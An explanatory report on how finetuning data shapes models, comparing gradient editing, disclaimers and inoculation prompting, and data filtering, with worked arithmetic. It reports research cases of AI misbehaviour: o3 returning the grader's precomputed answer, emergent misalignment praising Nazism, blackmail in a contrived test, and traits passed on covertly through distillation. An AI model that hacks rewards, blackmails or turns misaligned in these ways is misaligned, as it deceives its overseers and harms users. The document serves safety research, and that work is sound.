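# Shaping What a Model Learns from Finetuning Data: Editing Gradients Compared with Filtering and Labelling

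## How finetuning changes a model, and where one can intervene

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it, for example, to make a general model follow instructions or to give it new facts. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to predict these texts word by word. It tends to pick up whatever helps it do so, which can include the claims in the texts and the habits of the people or machines that wrote them.

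Sometimes a developer wants a model to learn only part of what the finetuning data would teach it. The data may contain false claims that the model should recognise as false, or records of bad behaviour that it should be able to identify without copying. The developer can leave these texts out (data filtering), add words that state what they are (labelling), or train on them unchanged but alter the numerical signal used to update the model (gradient-level intervention).

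Two kinds of behaviour are often named as ones to keep out of a model. One is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating instead of doing what its designers intended. Rogero explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that it arises because most training scores are only proxies for what people care about. In one case from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, but it wrote code that found the answer the grading software had already computed and returned that.

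Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. On a set of selected questions, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers, some praising Nazi ideology, 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

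### From a text to a change in the model

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that does come next in the text. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines the error, or loss, at each position as

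loss = −log p(next token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the text. A probability of 0.5 makes the loss about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 makes it about 4.6. The loss of a whole text is the average over its positions. At every position the model receives the true text so far, whatever it would have guessed itself.

This formula does not take into account whether the text is true. Suppose a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A good model gives "Sydney" a fairly low probability, so the loss is high and training pushes the probability up. If the sentence before it reads "The following is false", that warning is part of the model's context, but the target is still "Sydney". The model could lower the loss on this text by learning to predict "Sydney" only after such a warning, or by learning to predict it whether or not there is a warning.

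To lower the loss, the training software has to work out which way to move each parameter. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is a slope: as Tsvetkov (2022) puts it in lecture slides, it answers how much a small change in that parameter would influence the loss. The software first runs the text through the model to get the predictions (the forward pass), then works back from the loss through the layers to get the slopes (the backward pass). The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into an update, then moves every parameter a little against its slope. In the simplest version,

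new value = old value − step size × gradient

and the whole procedure repeats with the next batch of texts.

A model uses the same parameters for all texts, so a training step that improves its prediction of one text can change its answers on very different subjects. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, though *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that varies from one evaluation question to the next. Betley and colleagues tested finetuned copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps. Copies trained on insecure code diverged in misalignment from copies trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while their skill at the coding task kept improving. The curves gave little reason to think that stopping training early would solve the problem. A more selective intervention has to treat some texts,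 or some parts of what they contribute to training, differently from the rest.

### LoRA: training a small addition

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. They leave each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and add the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, a layer then computes

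output = W₀·x + B·A·x

Training changes only A and B. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. (A constant scaling factor on B·A doesn't matter here.) A starts with random values and B with zeros, so B·A is initially zero and finetuning begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can add B·A to W₀, so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

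If g is the gradient that reaches the layer's output during the backward pass, then the gradient for matrix B is g·(A·x)ᵀ and the gradient for matrix A is Bᵀ·g·xᵀ, where ᵀ marks a transpose. On the first step B is zero, so A's gradient is also zero and only B changes. Everything the layer learns from a text passes through these two small gradients, so they are a convenient place to intervene.

Results with LoRA may carry over to full finetuning when the dataset is not too large. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learned as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Those experiments compared how well the two methods learn, though, so an edit designed for the gradients of A and B might still fail on the gradient of a full weight matrix.

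### Three places to intervene and two aims

A developer can intervene before training by filtering the data, which means deciding whether each piece of text is used for training. The filter can work on documents, samples or single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters single tokens.

The developer can also keep the text and change the words around it, which sometimes works. When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for vulnerable code, for example for teaching, the models did not become similarly misaligned. They hypothesize that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. This approach works much less well for false claims. Models finetuned on documents labelled false still come to accept the claims in them, an effect known as Negation Neglect.

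The remaining place to intervene is the gradient. The developer runs the text through the model unchanged, then edits the resulting gradient before the optimiser uses it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies gradients by masks so that chosen data updates only a chosen part of the network. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) adds a correction computed by a small, separately trained network.

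These methods serve two aims. The first is to *limit* what the model learns, so that it ends up without some knowledge or habit, such as medical knowledge in Rathi and Radford's experiments. The second is to *frame* what the model learns, so that it learns the content together with a stance toward it (an epistemic frame). For example, the model should be able to recall what a document claimed and also treat the claim as fiction. Filtering can only limit, because a model learns nothing from a document it never trained on, including that the document is fiction. Labelling is the obvious way to frame, and changes to the gradient can be designed for either aim.

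The aims also call for different tests. Poor performance on the unwanted subject is good evidence that a method has limited learning, but it is nearly evidence against successful framing. A test of framing has to show that the model learned the document's content, because a model that learned nothing from the document may well reject a false claim using its earlier knowledge.

### One step with two parameters

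The differences are easier to see in a model with only two parameters. Suppose a text produces the gradient (4, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The last column below estimates how much each step changes the loss on this text, by multiplying each parameter's change by its original slope and adding the results.

| Option | Gradient the optimiser receives | Change in the parameters | Estimated change in loss |
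|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | (4, 2) | (−0.4, −0.2) | −2.0 |
| Filtering | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mask (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, −0.2) | −0.4 |
| Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, −1.2) | (−0.16, +0.12) | −0.4 |
| Adding the correction (−3, 1) | (1, 3) | (−0.1, −0.3) | −1.0 |

Ordinary finetuning changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest, whatever else the model learns from that change. Filtering out a text prevents it from changing the parameters, so the model learns neither the harmful part of the text nor any useful part.

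Labelling has no row because the developer does not choose the gradient it produces. The added words change the model's predictions, so the backward pass computes a new gradient. If that gradient were (3.9, 2.1), for example, the step would be (−0.39, −0.21), and the model would learn almost what it would have learned without the label. The gradient could also be quite different, and the developer has to train the model to find out.

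The mask multiplies the first entry by 0 and the second by 1, so this text can change only the second parameter. That alone does not stop the model from learning the text. If the slopes stayed the same, five masked steps would lower the loss as much as one plain step. The mask decides where the learning goes, and it limits what the final model knows only if the developer later switches off the second parameter, or if the text needed the first one. (In real networks Cloud and colleagues mostly place their masks on the outputs of a few layers, which also cuts off the gradient to the parameters behind them.)

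Projection removes the gradient's component along a direction that the developer wants the update to avoid, perhaps because movement along it has accompanied an unwanted trait. If that direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the component of the gradient (4, 2) along it is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) from the gradient leaves (1.6, −1.2). The resulting step has no component along the direction, which requires moving the second parameter up, whereas plain training would have moved it down. The estimated fall in loss is 0.4, the same as with the mask. The two steps leave the model in different places, but one cannot tell from the training loss which kind of limit a developer has applied.

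With the correction (−3, 1), both parameters still move down and the loss still falls, by half as much as in plain training, but most of the movement is now in the second parameter. This suits framing, where the model should keep learning from the text but end up different from a model trained on the text alone. The result depends on how the numbers −3 and 1 are chosen, since the arithmetic does not ensure that they are good ones.

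Most practical training uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Thinking Machines note that Adam moves each entry of A by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large the gradient. On a first step with Adam, the gradients (4, 2) and (1, 3) would both move the two parameters by about (−0.1, −0.1), so the correction would have no effect. The projected gradient would move them by about (−0.1, +0.1), which has a small component along the forbidden direction. The correction begins to have an effect as gradients vary from batch to batch. An edit's effect therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the optimiser's rescaling, and Penman adds his correction before it.

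### Where the borders blur

Some methods are hard to classify as either filtering or changing gradients. In the variant of token filtering that Rathi and Radford call loss masking, the model reads the whole document, but the training software drops the gradients that come from predicting the unwanted tokens. Although this happens in the backward pass, it makes sense to class it as filtering because its purpose and main effect are to give the model no training in producing those tokens. The filtering is incomplete because the unwanted tokens remain as context for the tokens after them, so the model may still learn to represent them. Rathi and Radford therefore also tried replacing them with a special placeholder.

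Skipping the loss on some tokens is not unusual. The finetuning objective in Hu and colleagues, for example, sums the loss over only the answer tokens, with the prompt as context.

A penalty added to the loss raises a different difficulty. Penman compares his method with in-context distillation, which trains on the documents in the usual way and adds a second term to the loss. That term measures how far the model's answers to a set of questions are from those of a teacher, a copy of the model whose prompt explains that the documents are fictional. The optimiser receives the sum of the two terms' gradients. If the second term contributed (−3, 1), the sum would be (1, 3), as in the last row of the table, and the resulting step would be the same.

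By that standard almost anything changes the gradient, including the ordinary texts that developers mix into a batch to keep the rest of the model working. A more useful, narrower test is whether the developer alters the gradient that this particular text produces or adds another source of gradient beside it. Gradient routing and Penman's correction alter the text's own gradient, while a penalty adds another source. The practical difference is that in-context distillation requires new questions and teacher answers for every subject, whereas Penman trains his correcting network once for a given model, frame and LoRA set-up and then applies it to documents it has never processed.

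## Labelling the data: disclaimers and training prompts

Labelling takes little effort, but its results depend heavily on the purpose of the added words. Warnings that a text is false or forbidden have had little effect on what models learn from it, while instructions that ask for the unwanted content during training have often kept it out of a model's ordinary behaviour.

### Disclaimers on false documents

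Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that take a false claim for granted, and the developer finetunes another model on them. They mostly used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they trained a LoRA on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from conceivable (a golfer turned down a move to a rival tour) to egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Models trained on unlabelled documents came to accept most of the claims, used them in code and rough estimates, and usually kept to them when a second model argued the opposite.

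The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both made the models less likely to accept the egregious claims, but had little or no effect on the other claims. A more eye-catching notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

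When asked whether a document with such a label was trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimer and recognised the document as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or uses it and learns the claim anyway, but their experiments can't tell which. Telling a finetuned model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense also lowered its acceptance of the claim only slightly.

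### Negation Neglect

According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues showed in 2026 that this effect is robust and named it Negation Neglect. In one of their main examples, about 10,000 documents claimed that the pop star Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They included Reddit threads arguing over whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Strongly worded passages before and after each document said that none of it had happened, but models finetuned on the documents still learned the claim as true.

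Penman measured the effect again on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. He trained it for 656 steps on the Sheeran documents, and separately on documents about an invented dentist in Portland, each time mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text (anchor data). He also ran many 20-step finetunes on a set of 24 invented novelists and a set of 50 invented entities, each from a different field. He then asked the models about the claims, with no document in the prompt. The table gives the share of answers that treated the content as false.

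| Test set | Labelled documents | Plain documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Dentist | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Novelists | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixed entities | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The labels helped on only one set, by five percentage points. This does not show that they backfire, because the whole gap between the averages comes from the dentist runs, where the figure for plain documents has a margin of error of ±0.20. The invented subjects are a cleaner test because the model has no earlier knowledge it could use to reject the claims. However, the original Qwen model graded the answers about them, while the stronger GPT-5.5 graded the Sheeran and dentist runs.

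The effect extends to behaviour as well as facts. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues also finetuned a model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it took up the behaviour at nearly the same rate as a model finetuned on the same demonstrations without labels. Penman gives no figures for this and did not repeat the experiment.

A model readily treats a claim as false when it sees the labelled document in its prompt, so the label must lose its effect during finetuning. Penman wonders whether the label makes up too small a share of the tokens, but he does not test this. Slocum and colleagues' results are some evidence against it, since a long disclaimer worked no better than a one-sentence disclaimer on the more plausible claims.

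According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues attribute the label's failure to a bias in finetuning toward representing claims as true. A solution that respects the label exists, but it is unstable, and continued training eventually moves the model away from it. Penman's own training curves fit this description. His models began near the original model's neutral answers and drifted toward accepting the claim as they trained on more documents. But plain documents produced much the same drift, so the curves show that the label fails but not where the bias comes from.

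### Signals of reliability that models do learn

Where a text comes from can affect what a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions linking each alias to a person. They tagged each definition with one of two random strings, using the first for definitions that agreed with the answers and the second for those that didn't.

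In a second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the difference lay in how the model used what it had learned.

The effect is real but small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it grew with model size and with the consistency of the tags. The model also partly learned the unreliable definitions, which left it slightly worse at answering in the first stage than if it had seen no definitions. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, a third tag that the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

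Slocum and colleagues found no such sensitivity when they rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none. The two results may differ because relying on the right random tag helped the model predict other texts in the first stage, whereas heeding a disclaimer in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues or Penman would not have helped a model predict any other text. If so, a developer might be able to first train a model to heed disclaimers and then use them, but none of these experiments tested this with disclaimers in plain language.

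A marker can also affect what a model says without affecting what it accepts. In their main runs, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a short tag and excluded it from the loss. The finetuned models then mentioned the false claim much less often in unrelated conversations, but still accepted it when asked. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) puts the claim itself in a marked block before each document. These finetuned models accept claims in such a block more readily than the original model does, but stop accepting them when challenged repeatedly. So acceptance can depend partly on context, at least when the context contains the claim.

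### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach to a disclaimer. The developer keeps the bad examples in the training data, adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and removes the instruction when the model is deployed.

In a harmless first test, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both behaviours. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When tested without that instruction, the finetuned model answered in English, often still in capitals. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, adding the instruction during training raised the share of answers in capitalised English from 1% to 35% under one neutral test prompt, and from 2% to 75% under another that also asked for concise answers.

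Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three kinds of data: insecure code, reward hacking and odd aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned narrow behaviours like writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described the broad trait and not the narrow one.

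Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting*, using data that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit.

| Training data | Model | What the training prompt asks for | Result without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that hard-codes the answer to a visible test | Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only that test | Less hacking and more correct code; two of four prompts beat the original model |
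| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high score | Llama 3 8B | Higher scores for such reviews | The best prompt recovers most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths replies that always agree with the user | Gemma 2B | Behaving as if the user is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Qwen 2 7B | A mean or harassing reply | Four of five prompts reduce harassment |

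For the Reddit replies, the baseline is a model trained without inoculation and given a safety instruction only at test time. Inoculation can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Why a request might help

The usual explanation is that the request leaves the model with less to learn. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives each possible next token a raw score. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.99, and training raises the score sharply. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise the probability to 0.9, which would shrink the slope to −0.1.

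Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect on the finished model. Suppose a trait has strength T* in the training data, and the untrained model shows it at strength Tₛ when it receives the inoculation prompt. If training brings the model fully up to T* under that prompt, then

increase in the trait without the prompt = k × (T* − Tₛ)

where k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, let T* be 90, Tₛ be 70 and k be 0.5. The trait then increases by 10 points. If the model originally shows the trait at strength 5, ordinary finetuning would increase it by 85, since the training and test prompts are the same and k is 1.

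The change of context is a possible confounder. Under the formula, a prompt that elicits nothing would still cut the increase from 85 to 42.5 if it made the training context different enough from ordinary use to give the same k. The post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that some of the measured benefit does come from this change, but it can't quantify how much. The change probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much worse than requests for the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo closely resembling a working prompt, but without the mention of flawed code, did not prevent misalignment.

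Two studies give more direct evidence that elicitation matters. Wichers and colleagues found that, in four of five cases, prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better when used in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German, then finetuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice". The prompt inoculated the model against speaking German under a different persona, but had no effect if they hadn't first taught the model about Alice.

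Other results don't fit this explanation well. In the fifth case, the coding experiment with Qwen 2, the prompts worked even though none of them elicited any reward hacking from the untrained model. They may have made hacks more likely, but not likely enough to appear, which the researchers did not check. Tan and colleagues trained a model on number lists that covertly transmitted a love of owls. Telling the model during training that it *hated* owls blocked the preference, while telling it that it loved birds did not. This looks more like an effect of the word "owl" than of a request for the preference.

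The method also has a drawback, since the wanted skill has to carry over from one context to another too. Wichers and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief, with a prompt asking for brevity, and the model learned almost only the playfulness. But when the replies were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. A prompt that elicits the bad behaviour can also be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit harmful advice often failed on the untrained model, possibly because it refused.

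### What stays in the model

Inoculation changes when a model shows a behaviour, but often doesn't remove the behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models looked aligned on standard questions. But the models became misaligned again when given prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, even if those prompts were innocent or had the opposite meaning. Similarly, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching gave misaligned answers when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose. This training data had seemed harmless in the original work on emergent misalignment.

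Two later papers also find that prompts can revive a behaviour after inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word as the inoculation cue. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the cue appeared in its prompt, and prompts that negated the cue often still triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts best revive a behaviour when they put the model in internal states close to those it had in training, and that similarity of wording is a weaker predictor. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model family.

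Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment, though still some, when the model was trained on examples it had written itself or on examples that included reasoning. They chose these conditions because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used inoculation in production reinforcement learning, where both probably hold. Inoculating more selectively may also help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), selective inoculation leaked less of the unwanted trait than the standard form in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

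### Facts, behaviours and requests

It is tempting to conclude that labels fail for facts and work for behaviours. The experiments divide along a different line.

| | Added words call the content false or forbidden | Added words ask for the content |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Models mostly still accept them | Models do not accept them, at least after training on chats |
| Bad behaviour | The model adopts it at nearly the unlabelled rate | Models show it much less by default |

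The result in the upper right cell comes from Slocum and colleagues, who finetuned a model on chats that supported a false claim, under a system prompt that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When tested without that prompt, the finetuned model did not accept the claim. Putting ordinary disclaimers into such chats instead reduced the model's acceptance of egregious claims only. The effect seems to depend on whether the added words describe the content or request it.

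The account based on surprise explains part of this. A request makes the text that follows more probable and so weakens the gradient, while calling a behaviour forbidden should, if anything, make it less probable and leave the model with more to learn. But the long disclaimer on the documents failed even though it also summarised the false story, which must have made the text easier to predict. An instruction to pretend, placed at the top of documents but not in chats, was only partly effective.

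Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend activates a role-playing persona, and that training then changes this persona instead of the model's ordinary truthful character. This would explain why chats work better, since the model already has a role in a chat. Tan and colleagues draw a similar comparison with gradient routing. In gradient routing, however, the developer decides which parameters an example may change, whereas the researchers here have only inferred a separate persona from the model's answers and have not located it in the network.

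It is also unclear how long the separation lasts. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation seemed to weaken with more training steps, perhaps because training overrode the model's initial understanding of the instruction. This resembles the drift under Negation Neglect, so requests and disclaimers may differ partly in how fast the drift happens. It is also not known whether the instruction to pretend can teach the model a claim as fiction, as well as keep the model from accepting it. Slocum and colleagues measured whether the model accepted the false story, but not whether it could still recount the story as fiction.

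## Filtering the data: documents, tokens and samples

Filtering avoids the problem that made the disclaimers fail. If a developer could identify and remove every unwanted text, none would contribute to any update, regardless of the optimiser or the length of training. But the model may still infer some of the missing content from the remaining texts, and a user can supply it later in a prompt or through further finetuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes even sophisticated data selection as a proxy for what the finished model will know.

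### Missed documents and false alarms

In practice, developers use a classifier to choose which documents to remove. It misses some unwanted documents and flags some harmless ones. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted. Most classifiers give each document a score, so a developer can raise recall by lowering the score needed to flag a document, but this usually reduces precision.

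O'Brien and colleagues faced this trade-off in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) when they filtered dangerous biology out of pretraining data, the much larger collection of texts from which a model first learns language. Their biology classifier had 44% precision at 98% recall, and the filtering removed over 8% of the data. At these rates, filtering a collection of about 12,500 documents would remove 1,000, of which 440 would be unwanted and 560 harmless. Those 440 would be 98% of the unwanted documents, so about nine more would get through.

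| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 440 | 9 | 449 |
| Harmless | 560 | 11,491 | 12,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11,500 | 12,500 |

The filter cuts the share of unwanted documents from 3.6% to less than 0.1%, but also removes just under 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are rough because the classifier's precision falls when unwanted documents are rarer than in its test set.

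The harmless losses probably fall mostly on ordinary biology and medicine, which look most like the target, so the model's knowledge of those subjects may suffer more than 5% suggests. The missed documents could matter too. In a collection of 100 million documents, the same rate leaves 72,000 of them, and Rathi and Radford note that a model that learns efficiently might need only a few mislabelled examples. (Gradient routing is partly an attempt to tolerate such misses.)

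### Filtering single tokens

Unwanted content often appears in otherwise useful documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which still learned some basic French from the occasional French phrase in them. A document filter can only keep such a phrase or discard the whole document.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep everything else, including biology. If their classifier flags "ibuprofen" in the sentence "The patient took ibuprofen for the pain", loss masking only skips the loss on that word, so the model still reads it before predicting "for". Removal replaces the word with a placeholder, which makes the text less coherent but prevents the model from learning anything about the word from this sentence.

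Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers. The advantage grew with model size. They estimated that an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering, and over 7,000 times less to match one trained with token removal. The larger figure is approximate. Their models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so it probably depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one.

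A high loss on medical text is weak evidence by itself, because loss masking acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their scores on other subjects did not drop noticeably. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a weaker effect.

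The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though they knew little medicine. Token filtering can work with a poor classifier if the developer flags tokens at lower scores and has enough compute for pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi found a more mixed result. They trained models of about a billion parameters with each kind of filter removing 20% of the tokens. Compared with no filtering, token filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 3.04 and document filtering raised it by 1.27. But token filtering also raised the loss on biology questions more, by 1.01 against 0.44. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's result, because they compared the filters at equal medical loss.

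Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, combines a filter with a gradient-level intervention. It removes the most medical documents from ordinary pretraining. Every 50 steps, it takes one step on some of the removed documents with the sign of the gradient reversed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. In the earlier example with two parameters, the gradient (4, 2) would become (−4, −2).

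The researchers finetuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At a billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens with DETER, 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. DETER required about twenty times as many tokens as document filtering, but that is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, so someone with a modest collection of medical papers could undo much of the effect. DETER barely changed the loss on general text but raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59.

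### Why filtering finetuning data often fails

These experiments concern knowledge that the model has not yet learned. Filtering has been less successful in finetuning, which starts from a model already trained on text about many kinds of behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT, not from later reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* that the obvious remedy for an unwanted trait, deleting the SFT responses that show it, works surprisingly poorly.

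Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini. It expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is really 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test. To find out where these traits come from, they took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and finetuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with responses from a different source (the teacher).

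Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's original data. Responses from two other companies' models gave a similar pattern, so these two traits seem to come largely from the teacher's responses. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

Engels and Nanda then looked at the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's, the date confusion went away. When they dropped the prompts instead, almost nothing changed. They found the same contrast for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

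Dropping the offending responses and replacing them both take them out of training, so their presence can't explain the difference. Dropping them leaves the model with few examples of how to handle dates, and it seems to rely instead on what it learns from Gemini's other responses. Replacing them gives the model examples of the better behaviour, which produce their own gradients. How the remaining responses pass on the trait is unclear. They might contain mild versions of it that a filter can't detect, or the model might infer what sort of assistant would write them and adopt the rest of its character.

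The evidence on blackmail is harder to interpret because almost every swap of responses affected it. Using Gemini's responses for 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to increase blackmail. The results are preliminary, and replacing a response is a larger intervention than removing one. Still, they suggest that a developer who finds bad examples should consider rewriting them before deciding to delete them.

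### Traits that the data do not show

A model can also pick up a trait of the model that generated its training data, even when the data have nothing to do with that trait. Anthropic calls this subliminal learning, and the number lists that passed on a love of owls are an example. Misalignment can spread in the same way through data that look harmless. The effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. Engels and Nanda's teacher and student started from different initial parameters, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results.

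However, an unwanted trait can sometimes spread between models that don't share a base model. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher model, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Students finetuned on its reasoning and answers, including one from Google's Gemma family and one based on Llama, also became motivated reasoners. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter that searched the data for broken rules would have found nothing to remove.

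Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* provides a way to study such transfer without a large company's training system. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda recount in *GhostBusters* (2026) that Conmy transferred negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship between models, and that traits can still transfer after a filter removes the documents that obviously display them. Rosser and colleagues work with datasets from a poisoned teacher and a clean one, so they know the right answer in advance. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the poisoned trait without supervision. This could help a developer who suspects that a dataset carries an unwanted trait but can't find it in any single document.

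### Using gradients to choose samples

If harmful samples can look harmless, it may help to examine a sample's likely effect on the model as well as its content. Several recent filters use gradients to do this. Most of them still count as data filtering, because they use the gradient only to help decide whether to keep a sample. A sample that is kept contributes its unedited gradient to training, including any part the developer doesn't want.

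*GradShield* (2026) scores samples by how much finetuning on them would damage a model's safety training. Its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show that a sample's content can be a poor predictor of that damage. Attacks on the model succeeded 16% of the time after finetuning on one set of openly harmful samples, but 75% of the time after finetuning on samples that shifted the assistant's identity, even though the identity samples were less harmful in themselves. Filters that judge content, such as Llama Guard, were less effective on the identity samples, while *GradShield* outperformed the other defences on both kinds of data.

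A simpler score is the length of a sample's gradient. The gradient (4, 2), for example, has length √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, first discard samples with an unusually high or low loss. They then keep the samples in each batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, about a fifth of the batch.

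They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmless datasets in turn and measured how often attacks got it to comply with harmful requests. The average over the four stages was 36.7% with ordinary finetuning, 10.2% with their selection, and 31.1% when they kept the same share of samples at random, so training on less data explains little of the improvement. The samples with the largest gradients contained nothing a content filter would remove. Many were short-answer tasks, on which the original model would have given a much longer answer.

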